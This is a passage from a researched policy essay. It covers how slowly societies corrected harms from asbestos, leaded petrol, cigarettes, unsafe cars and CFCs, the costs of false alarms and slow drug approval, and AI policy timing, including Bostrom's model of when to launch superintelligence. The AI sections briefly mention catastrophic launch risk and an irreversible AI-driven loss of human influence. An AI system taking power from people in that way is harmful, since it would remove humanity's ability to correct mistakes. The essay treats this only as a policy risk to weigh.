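Gee and Greenberg report that directors of Turner Brothers, a British asbestos manufacturer, tried to suppress Doll's finding that the company's long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Doll published it anyway in 1955. The industry's cartels also worked to slow the spread of substitutes. The British government did little to enforce its asbestos-dust rules, prosecuting only two firms between 1931 and 1968.

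Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, a real scientific difficulty that helped the companies. By the time researchers have measured the effect of one level of dust, factories have usually reduced it. A company can then say that today's workers are safe, and nobody can prove otherwise for another twenty to forty years. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray made this argument to the British committee in 1906, and others repeated it for most of the century.

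In 1989 the EPA tried to phase out most asbestos products in the United States, but an asbestos-products company, backed by trade associations, got the rule overturned in court. The challengers argued that the rule would save three lives in 13 years at a cost of at least $128 million. Scientific American considers industry pressure a clear part of the American delay, but warns that it is rarely possible to say why something did not happen.

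The lead industry's part is more ambiguous. It knew that the concentrated additive could kill, because its own workers had died. It then paid for most of the research on lead in petrol for the next forty years, much of it by Robert Kehoe, medical adviser to the company that sold the additive. Kehoe maintained that the body copes with lead below a threshold and that ordinary Americans were well under it. Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken a normal level for a natural one. The industry therefore did much to preserve the uncertainty, but this is not evidence that it knew about the lost IQ points. The child psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published the first strong evidence of harm to children without symptoms only in 1979. McFarland and colleagues write that people considered the exposures of the peak years harmless at the time.

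Carmakers fought the air bag largely in the open, through lawsuits and lobbying. The Supreme Court called their campaign "the regulatory equivalent of war". But some doubts were real. When the Department of Transportation prepared the new rule, it was still unsure how many people would use automatic belts, the main alternative. Opponents had also warned that a bag inflating at over 100 miles an hour could hurt children, and air bags later killed 242 people, many of them children.

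Carmakers were not alone in resisting. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst think deferring to the industry's timetable on air bags may well have led to deaths. But they also blame courts that struck down safety rules, politicians who lost interest, and drivers who were furious at any attempt to make them buckle up.

### Dates chosen with hindsight

A sensible official could have recognised the warning about cigarettes at the time, without hindsight. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues reviewed the objections to the evidence against cigarettes. They wrote that if the findings had concerned a new product, without hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry behind it, people would generally have regarded the danger as "beyond dispute".

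The 1964 committee is even better evidence. The Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, could veto any candidate for the committee, the industry had recommended two of the members, and the organisers excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. The committee still concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

Another useful test is what people did with their own money, because they acted without hindsight. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, although British factory inspectors had found too little evidence for further action a year earlier. The refusals show that the evidence was good enough to justify cheaper measures, such as controlling the dust and keeping the mortality statistics that Lucy Deane had proposed twenty years before, but not that it justified a ban in 1918, twelve years before the first health survey of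 asbestos workers.

All these cases still have a bias, because people write histories of the warnings that turned out to be right. An official in 1957 also faced warnings that proved false, and acting on those has drawbacks too.

The objection is most damaging for lead. Patterson showed in 1965 that Americans carried an unnatural amount of lead, but he did not show how it affected children. Even the first cuts were made in good part because leaded petrol ruins catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes. If the warning date is 1979, when Needleman published his study, the correction had already begun and the strict delay toll is zero. If the date is 1965, the toll is between 150 and 220 million lost IQ points, and if it is 1925, the toll includes most of the damage that leaded petrol ever did to American children.

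## Losses that continued after the correction

Earlier decisions would not have ended any of these harms at once, because the decisions that governments eventually made did not. The EPA ordered the first cuts in the lead content of petrol in 1973. Yet according to McFarland and colleagues' figures by birth years, about 54 million Americans born in 1976 or later had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as young children. They make up nearly a third of the 170 million people alive in 2015 who had exceeded that level.

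Losses continue after the decision to correct a harm because the correction takes time to reach everyone, illness can appear decades after exposure, and some damage is permanent.

### Replacing old petrol and old cars

The table gives the share of each group with more than 5 µg/dL in early childhood.

| Born | Share above 5 µg/dL |
|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 100% |
| 1976–80 | 99% |
| 1981–85 | 73% |
| 1986–90 | 37% |
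| 1991–95 | 24% |
| 1996–2000 | 13% |
| 2001–05 | 6% |
| 2011–15 | 1% |

The share of children counted as exposed fell below half only for those born in the late 1980s, about 15 years after the EPA's order. But a fixed threshold makes the early progress look slower than it was. A child with 8 µg/dL instead of 20 still counts as exposed, but by Gould's slopes has lost nearly three fewer IQ points. McFarland and colleagues estimated the figure for 1981–85 by linear interpolation, because no national survey took children's blood between 1980 and 1988.

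Car safety standards took just as long to have their full effect. Kahane's risk index, which sets a 1955 vehicle at 100, was still above 90 in 1975, seven years after the first federal standards took effect, because many older cars were on the road. Kahane writes that it takes some years to show that even a very effective feature such as electronic stability control works, and some more before carmakers can build it into every new vehicle. The new vehicles then have to replace the old ones.

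The index fell abruptly only between 1984 and 1988, when new state laws got millions of people to wear seat belts that had been in their cars for years. It dropped from 86 to 75, or nearly three points a year, compared with less than one point a year between 1966 and 1984.

However early a safety rule comes, people keep dying while older products without the required feature remain in use. If old cars leave the road evenly over the 20 years after a new feature becomes compulsory, on average half the cars lack it during that time, so the country gets half the benefit. NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags save about 2,500 lives a year, so the missing half would come to 25,000 lives over the 20 years. A seat belt law saves lives much sooner because the belts are already in the cars. Quitting smoking needs no new equipment either, but addiction made that correction slow too.

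### Diseases that followed decades later

American cigarette consumption peaked in the early 1960s at about 4,400 per adult a year and fell to about 1,200 by 2012. Lung cancer death rates peaked among men around 1990, nearly 30 years after consumption did, and among women roughly a decade after that, since many women had taken up smoking later than men.

The delay also appears in Kahane's comparison of car safety and medicine. He estimates the risk of dying from disease between the ages of 60 and 70, with 1960 set at 100. The index for heart disease fell to 35 by 2010. The index for cancer was 102 in both 1980 and 1990 and then fell by about 20 points over the next two decades. Kahane suggests that the high cancer figures may reflect people who started smoking in the 1940s and 1950s and were in their sixties by then. This is only rough support, because the index covers all cancers and he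 estimated it only every ten years, so it cannot date the peak closely.

Heart disease improved sooner partly because the new drugs, diets and emergency treatments work fairly quickly. By contrast, the U.S. Surgeon General reported that deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which includes emphysema, climbed steadily over the 50 years after the 1964 report. The lag after a correction can thus vary greatly between diseases, although smoking was not the only influence on any of them.

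Latency also makes a correction hard to judge while it is under way. In 1985, lung cancer deaths were still rising because of cigarettes smoked long before, although Moolgavkar and colleagues estimated that the decline in smoking was already preventing thousands of deaths a year. An official who looked only at the number of lung cancer deaths could reasonably have concluded that twenty years of tobacco control had failed.

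### The people who keep the damage

McFarland and colleagues project that Americans living in 2030 will have lost a total of 709,054,633 IQ points to lead, or 2.03 a person. That is 115 million points (14%) fewer than in 2015. The total falls because people die, not because anyone regains lost points. The average falls faster because people born since then have much less lead in their blood.

The projection assumes that everyone born after 2016 has the same exposure as children born that year, so each year's births add a small new loss. It also assumes that people of the same age die at the same rate whatever their childhood exposure. If lead shortens lives, as the research on heart disease suggests, the 2030 total will be somewhat lower than projected because the people who lost most will have died sooner.

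People born between 1966 and 1975, who lost the most, will be about 55 to 64 years old in 2030. Researchers now suspect that childhood exposure to lead raises the risk of heart disease and dementia in later life. If they are right, some of the harm from the leaded petrol of the 1970s will appear only half a century after the exposure ended.

Lead also remains in soil, pipes and old paint. McFarland and colleagues wrote in 2022 that thousands of places in the United States had lasting lead problems, many of them as bad as those in Flint, the Michigan city where lead got into the tap water. Some American aircraft still burned leaded fuel at that time. Children now have far less lead in their blood than their parents did at the same age, but still several times as much as children had before industrialisation. Cities could in principle remove the contamination by replacing pipes and digging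 out soil.

### A treaty that worked, and an eighty-year wait

Ozone depletion is the best-known environmental harm that governments corrected by agreement. The European Environment Agency dates the warning about CFCs to 1974. Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricts CFCs, in 1987, and every country has since ratified it.

CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the level of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica did not peak until about 2000, 13 years after the treaty and 26 years after the warning. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations' weather agency, co-sponsors an assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 outside the polar regions, 2045 over the Arctic and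 2066 over Antarctica, about 66 years after the peak there.

Newer statements differ on the recovery date. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, said in November that recovery was on track for later this century. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a news report on the same announcement, gives the 2070s. Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026), a Greek article based on European Space Agency data, still gives the 2060s. The later date may come from the new assessment, which is due in full at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

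The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, kept the air cold enough for ozone to break down over a wide area.

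Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the 2026 ozone hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles during the peak season, so the decline in these chemicals since 2000 made it roughly 9% to 17% smaller. That is a modest gain 39 years after the treaty, although it leaves out the much larger hole that would have formed if production had kept growing.

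The treaty also exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedstock emissions are holding back the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a delay of about seven years (range 6 to 11), which would move recovery outside the polar regions to about 2073.

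That is more than 30 years later than WMO's date for the same regions. The dates most likely differ because one is for chlorine and bromine and the other is for ozone. Ozone can return to its 1980 level while chlorine and bromine are still above theirs, because greenhouse gases cool the upper atmosphere and slow the reactions that destroy ozone there.

Thinner ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. As with smoking, the cancers come long after the exposure, so extra cases can keep increasing after the ozone layer has begun to heal. The extra cases are hard to count because ozone is only one influence on how much ultraviolet light reaches people. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026), a Portuguese-language article on the WMO bulletin, reports that ozone over the northern middle latitudes is 2% below its 1964–1980 average.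 Yearly ultraviolet doses in Europe have risen by up to 20% since 1995, but four-fifths of that rise comes from reduced cloud. People also changed how much they sunbathe, so skin cancer trends alone cannot be used to isolate the effect of ozone loss. An analyst has to model the ozone loss, the extra ultraviolet light and the resulting cancers in turn, much as McFarland and colleagues worked from petrol to blood lead to IQ.

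### Countries that corrected later

CFCs released in one country thin the ozone layer over every other country, so a treaty that covered only rich countries would not have been enough. Lead and cigarettes do most of their damage where people use them, so each country could decide whether and when to correct those harms.

Leaded petrol for cars was sold until 2021, when Algeria became the last country to stop selling it. That was 48 years after the EPA ordered the first American cuts and 25 years after the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles. Other sources of lead remain. McFarland and colleagues cite an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that 800 million children are exposed to high levels, largely because governments do too little to control industries such as battery recycling. The disputed estimate of 765 million IQ points lost worldwide is for 2019,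 more than two decades after the American ban.

Most of the world's smokers now live in low- and middle-income countries, and the United States accounts for only about 8% of the 5.8 million deaths smoking causes each year. Deaths will peak later in countries where smoking spread later. If the American gap of about 30 years between peak cigarette consumption and peak lung cancer deaths is typical, a country whose consumption peaked in 2010 can expect its worst years for lung cancer around 2040, whatever its government does now for long-time smokers, though quitting would still help many of them.

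The date given for a correction is therefore usually the date in one country. Judging by American dates alone makes societies seem to respond faster than they do.

### Who recovered what

The table sorts the losses by whether anyone got them back.

| Harm | Made good for the same people | Ended for later generations only | Never made good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Very little, since the deficits largely persist | High exposure in childhood | IQ points lost by people who grew up with leaded petrol |
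| Cigarettes | Much of the extra risk, for smokers who quit in time | Smoking as a normal part of adult life | About 20 million American deaths, 1965–2014 |
| Unsafe cars | The extra risk, for people who began wearing belts or bought safer cars | Cars without belts or crash protection | Deaths and disabling injuries |
| Ozone loss | Protection from the sun, for people young enough to see the recovery | The full Antarctic hole, for most people born after about 2066 | Skin cancers from the years of thin ozone |

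Almost everything in the first column is risk, meaning harm that had not yet happened. Quitting smoking seems to remove about 70% of the extra risk of death, judging by the death rates of current and former smokers in the pooled cohorts, though people who quit may also be more careful in other ways. Someone who first wore a seat belt in 1985 was safer that day, but neither change helped people who were already dead or dying.

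Money is the main exception, because compensation can restore a victim's lost income.

The sorting somewhat overstates how much of the harm was permanent, because the tolls are mostly measured in deaths and lost IQ points, which cannot heal. An analyst who counted broken bones or coughs would put many more losses in the first column. Even so, people cite the deaths and lost IQ points when they argue over whether these harms were serious, and society recovered from those losses only as people who had not suffered them replaced those who had.

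### Institutions that the harm left standing

None of these harms took away people's means of responding. Americans who had lost a few IQ points could still vote, and smokers' widows could still sue. Congress passed the 1966 safety act, the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration on air bags, and Doll published findings that an asbestos company wanted to suppress.

These institutions often worked badly. Elections both advanced and set back the air-bag rule, and a court overturned the EPA's phase-out of asbestos. Of all the cases, leaded petrol came closest to losing an institution altogether, because research on it depended on the lead industry's money during the decades when the government did least. Patterson could still challenge the industry's view because he was free to publish and other scientists were free to believe him.

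Because the losses take so long to end, institutions have to keep working long after the decision to correct the harm. WMO's forecast for 2066 holds only if current policies stay in place for another forty years. If nobody had checked the old assumption about how much feedstock escapes, leaks could have kept delaying the recovery unnoticed.

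## When waiting for proof is worth its cost

Every harm counted so far was real, so the tolls leave out the people who lose when officials restrict something harmless or hold back something that would have saved lives.

Waiting for proof means allowing an activity until good evidence shows that it does harm. How sensible this is depends on how often warnings are false and how much people lose when officials act on false ones.

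### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have published long lists of scares that they say led to needless regulation. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 such cases and checked each one against the scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. Four cases met this definition. Their full list breaks down as follows.

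| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would have created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most costly of the four was the response to swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The expected epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when doctors noticed that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, was more common among them than among the unvaccinated. By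 mid-December there were 107 reported cases, six of them fatal, and the government suspended the programme.

It was still a reasonable decision. The 1957 flu pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a one-in-ten chance of a repeat meant 7,000 expected deaths.

The other three mistakes did less damage. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn to make up for expected losses to a blight, which turned out much milder than the year before. In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not seem to operate in people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies found harm, and was then slow to approve other irradiated foods.

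Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced because false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and regulators can catch them quickly. Food irradiation fits the second claim poorly, since 15 years passed between the bacon decision and the approval of irradiated spices in 1983.

The four false alarms among the 88 cases also don't show what share of all regulations were mistakes, because critics chose the cases. False alarms are hard to confirm, since researchers rarely prove that something is safe. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Some of the 32 unsettled risks may well be imaginary. Among the 32 cases that were settled as either real or false, one in eight was false. If every unsettled case were also false, false alarms would make up 41% of the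 whole list.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the classification in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner accept that some of the sorting is subjective, and say they made their criteria as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it.

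Their best evidence is that their critics found few clear cases of needless precaution, despite having every reason to look hard. When the editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to send in examples, no suitable ones emerged.

But caution can also do harm by delaying useful things, and lists of scares are a poor place to look for that harm. The National Academies make the general point that how well caution protects people depends on whether it has significant opportunity costs. In medicine, caution does have significant opportunity costs.

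### Deaths from slow drug approval

Most regulators need some evidence of harm before they can restrict a product, but no company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA has approved it as safe and, since 1962, as effective.

Waiting for proof had its great success with thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in more than 40 countries before doctors linked it to severe birth defects. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, withheld approval while she looked into reports of nerve damage. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, Americans largely escaped the thousands of birth defects that occurred abroad.

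The same caution has also led to deaths. Beta blockers are heart drugs that reduce the risk of a second heart attack, and European doctors used them widely by the mid-1970s. The FDA held up approvals because the drugs had caused cancer in animals. When it approved one in 1981, it said that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year, according to an opinion column in The New American. *How many people has the FDA killed today?* (2014), a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It!, reports that Louis Lasagna of Tufts University put the deaths during the delay at 119,000.

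The estimate of 119,000 is exactly seven times 17,000, so it is probably a simple multiplication. As with air bags, that method is sound for a long delay. But 17,000 was the most lives the agency thought the drug might save, so 119,000 is an upper limit. Even half that number would be about as many deaths as the air-bag delay caused.

Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, tried to estimate the harm from delaying new drugs in general. He listed diseases for which new drugs had made a large difference and, with advice from medical experts, estimated how much of the fall in deaths was due to the drugs. For 1960 to 1977, he estimated 33 to 68 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, mostly from high blood pressure and stroke. He then assumed that a delay simply postpones all the benefits.

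There were about 220 million Americans in 1977, so by then the drugs were preventing 73,000 to 150,000 deaths a year. If they had all arrived a year late, the total loss over the 17 years would have been one year of that benefit, or roughly 43,000 to 88,000 lives a decade. A year is a plausible delay, since the General Accounting Office found that approvals were 6 to 18 months faster in four of the five foreign countries it examined. But Gieringer calls his mortality figures best guesses, and the calculation assumes that the FDA delayed every drug.

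The 1962 law may also have kept some drugs from being developed. The economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from 41 a year to 16 after the law. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions, according to Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*. Gieringer, though sympathetic, points out that the slowdown began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had similar slowdowns. Drug companies may have become more careful after thalidomide. Peltzman's comparison with Britain partly answers these objections, because the number of new American drugs fell by 54% relative to Britain's.

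Approving drugs quickly can also harm patients. In 1982 the FDA approved the arthritis drug Oraflex on a faster track, and its maker had to withdraw it after it proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American patients. Free the People's *FDA Approval Process for New Drugs is a Death Sentence for Americans* reports that Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard found that drugs approved faster are more likely to need later changes to their safety labels, though he considers the extra risk reasonable for a promising drug against a life-threatening disease. The known harm from Oraflex is still far smaller than any of the estimates of harm from delay.

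The two kinds of victim are not equally visible. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in 1974, said he could not find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, as The Patriot Post (2011) quotes him. Patients who die because a drug was not approved do not know that this is the reason. With asbestos, the people a ban would have saved were anonymous, and officials acted too slowly. In both cases officials avoided the losses they could be blamed for. So there is no general rule that governments act too late on warnings, because their response depends on whose losses are visible.

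Gieringer proposes letting companies sell new drugs with clear warnings and leaving the decision to patients. That could work when the person taking the risk also gets the benefit, but children who breathed lead from other people's cars could not choose whether to take the risk.

### Bostrom's case against delaying superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the drug-lag argument to AI. He treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as the delayed medicine because he thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

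He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, death rates fall permanently to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability $x$, launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%.

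In reality people could also launch later, once safety research has reduced the risk. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now (1/40) and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls continuously at a rate $r$. The wait that maximises expected years of life is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. The table gives the result in years for some sample values.

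| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year | By 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work progresses very quickly, and pointless if it progresses very slowly, unless the risk is extreme. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to test, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

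Under the model, an immediate launch is best even at a 50% risk of killing everyone if safety improves by only 1% a year. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the model. The result comes from the assumption that people would live 1,400 years after superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk in the simple version would be 33% instead of 97%. Bostrom counts only people alive now, so the loss of all future generations is left out. He is open about both choices, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

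In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote the calculation in support of acceleration, although it leaves out nearly all the moral and practical problems. Evidently it was Bostrom who replied that he would not endorse this way of valuing outcomes as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

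*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had reached the milder conclusion that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Binder added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

The model is also limited for slow harms because it treats the danger as sudden death at launch. It could represent a permanent loss of influence only as a lower quality of life afterwards. Even if life after the launch were half as good as life now, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 94%, because the extra centuries of life far outweigh everything else.

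### The value of keeping an option open

In Bostrom's later models, which include safety tests, the best policy is to launch if the tests go well and wait if they do not, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. The economic reasoning behind this policy goes back to two 1974 papers. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody knows how much people will value it later. Because preserved land can still be developed but lost wilderness cannot be recovered, they showed that keeping the option open has value even to someone who is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average will make too many irreversible decisions.

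A small example shows how it works. Suppose an activity does one unit of harm a year, and people find out after ten years. If they then stop it, the toll is 10. If the harm starts at the same rate but grows continuously at 20% a year until they stop it, the toll is

$$\int_0^{10} e^{0.2t}\,dt = \frac{e^2-1}{0.2} \approx 32$$

If nobody can stop it, the toll over a century is 100.

Suppose the harm is real only with probability $p$, and the activity brings a benefit of $b$ a year in the same units. Officials can allow the activity at once, or ban it for ten years and lift the ban if it proves harmless. Either way, they learn in year ten whether the harm is real.

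If the activity can be stopped, both policies lead to the same outcome after year ten, so only the first decade matters. Over that decade, allowing the activity brings a benefit of $10b$, where $b$ is the yearly benefit, and an expected harm of $p$ times the toll, where $p$ is the probability that the activity is harmful. With a benefit of 0.5 units a year, allowing it is better if $p$ is below 50% when the harm is steady, or below 16% when it grows.

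If they cannot stop the activity, its benefit and harm both continue for the century. Allowing it is worth $100b - 100p$, and the temporary ban is worth $90b(1-p)$. Allowing it now is better only if p, the probability of harm, is below 9%.

Suppose the probability of harm is 30%. An official who ignores the fact that the truth will come out expects an average net gain of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 units a year. Over the century, starting now yields 20 units and starting in ten years yields 18, so the official starts now. But banning the activity for ten years lets the official make the ban permanent if the activity proves harmful. This gives a 70% chance of 90 years at 0.5 units, or 31.5 units on average. That is 13.5 units more than starting in ten years regardless of the evidence. Economists call this gain from being able to respond to new information quasi-option value.

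If the activity could be stopped later, allowing it now would be worth 33.5 units, slightly more than the ban. In that case, the ban would not be needed to keep the later choice open.

The same question came up over swine flu. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have kept the doses available while delaying injections, which cannot be undone. Others thought that distributing the vaccine after an outbreak had begun would take too long, but Hansen and Tickner found that the committee never properly discussed storing it.

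### When caution cannot be undone

The comparison above assumes that officials lift the ban once they know the activity is harmless. They may not. In some cases nobody can learn whether a thing is harmful except by allowing it, and in others the ban survives the evidence. The choice is then between allowing the activity and never having it. With the same benefit of 0.5 units a year, the probabilities of harm below which allowing it wins are much higher:

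| If the harm is real | Ban ends when the activity proves harmless | Ban is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, stopped in year 10 | 50% | 91% |
| Growing at 20% a year, stopped in year 10 | 16% | 65% |
| Cannot be stopped | 9% | 50% |

At a 30% probability of harm, a temporary ban beats allowing an activity that nobody could later stop. A permanent ban does not.

Bostrom gives several reasons a pause on AI might not end. People who delay a launch once may delay it again for the same reasons. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even as the old and sick die. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require controls that push governments toward totalitarianism. He thinks the risk of a permanent pause is greatest under an international ban, because no country would be left to show the others what they were missing. The risk is smallest when a leading company gives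 up part of its lead to do more safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

American nuclear power is the usual precedent. John Graham, one of the critics whose examples Hansen and Tickner checked, argues that the halt in new plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the industry was already collapsing for financial reasons. By late 1975, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished plants and cancelled nine. There was never a formal ban, so the case provides little evidence about whether governments lift bans.

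A finite delay also does irreversible damage, because people die waiting for a drug. That loss is limited, though, because it stops growing when the ban ends, as it did when the FDA eventually approved beta blockers. A mistake that removes people's ability to correct it has no such limit. It could be an AI-driven loss of influence, if that proves irreversible, or a ban whose enforcers cannot be removed. The sensible comparison is therefore between the chances of these two outcomes, but Bostrom's list of ways a pause could go wrong gives no probabilities.

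### How much evidence AI policy should require

Officials can use the same numbers to help judge how much evidence to require. If a harm would be steady and people could stop it, officials can reasonably wait to act until the harm is more likely than not to be real. If it would grow quickly or could not be stopped, a much smaller probability justifies a temporary restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over precaution makes sense if AI's harms are mostly steady and correctable.

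People who want strong evidence before rules are written have a good argument for waiting. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, describes how gradual progress would make the dangers of advanced AI visible. People now have to extrapolate to see those dangers, but as they get closer, people could look at what existing systems do. Ord thinks this could even make an agreement between the United States and China possible. On this view, rules written after that evidence arrives would be better aimed.

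The opposing argument is that waiting does not by itself produce the evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard makes governments systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are easy to measure, or that have happened before, get more attention than others. Companies also control much of the information about their own systems, and industries have used calls for more proof to delay regulation, as the tobacco companies did. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames scientists too, for waiting for very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm.

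Casper and his co-authors therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. They propose 15 goals for regulation, including registration of AI models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Such rules need far less justification than a ban because they sacrifice less of the activity's benefit. Suppose a reporting rule uses up 5% of that benefit, or 0.25 units over ten years, and reveals the harm in year five instead of year ten. If the harm is steady, stopping it early prevents 5 units of harm and gives up 2.5 units of benefit, so the rule is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10%. If the harm grows at 20% a year, stopping it early cuts the total from 32 units to about 9, and the threshold falls to just above 1%. For a ban, the thresholds were 50% and 16%.

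These calculations assume that the rule works. A badly designed reporting rule could cost just as much and reveal nothing, and Bostrom warns that compliance work can crowd out work on the actual risks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its risks comes slowly, so acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. The report summarises the science for governments that disagree about what to do, and it does not recommend particular policies. The science cannot determine how much a government should be willing to lose while it waits.

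The reporting rule in the example also does not reduce the toll of a harm that cannot be stopped. The toll is 100 whether people learn of the harm in year five or year ten.

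## How often entrenched power has been reversed

In those calculations, a harm that nobody could stop had by far the largest toll, and a loss of power is the most likely example of such a harm. But people who lose power sometimes get it back. Political scientists have counted how often this happens when a country becomes less democratic. Their figures for recent decades range from about one in eight to seven in ten, mostly because they disagree about what counts as getting power back.

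### The U-turn study

The largest count comes from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which combines ratings from thousands of scholars and country experts. Its Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech and association.

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, used the index to look for "U-turns", in which a country became less democratic and then turned back, between 1900 and 2022. They applied three rules:

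1. A decline starts with a drop of at least 0.01 in a year and must add up to at least 0.10.
2. It ends when the index rises by 0.03 in one year or 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without a yearly change of 0.01.
3. It becomes a U-turn if a recovery, which must also add up to at least 0.10, begins within five years of the end of the decline.

They found 204 finished declines, of which 98, or 48%, became U-turns. The share was 42% for declines before the mid-1990s (66 of 158) and 70% for those since (32 of 46). In the average U-turn, the decline took 2.9 years, the country stayed at the bottom for 2.4 more, and the recovery took 3.7. The 98 U-turns took place in 65 countries, and 68 of them ended within 0.10 of the starting level, 23 higher and 7 lower. The version published in 2025 adds another year of data and puts the share at 52% overall and 73% in the last 30 years.

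Countries recovered even from dictatorship. In 93 of the 98 cases, the country was an autocracy at its lowest point. Democracy broke down completely in 39 of the 44 U-turns that began in democracies, and almost all of those countries became democracies again.

### Unfinished declines and generous definitions
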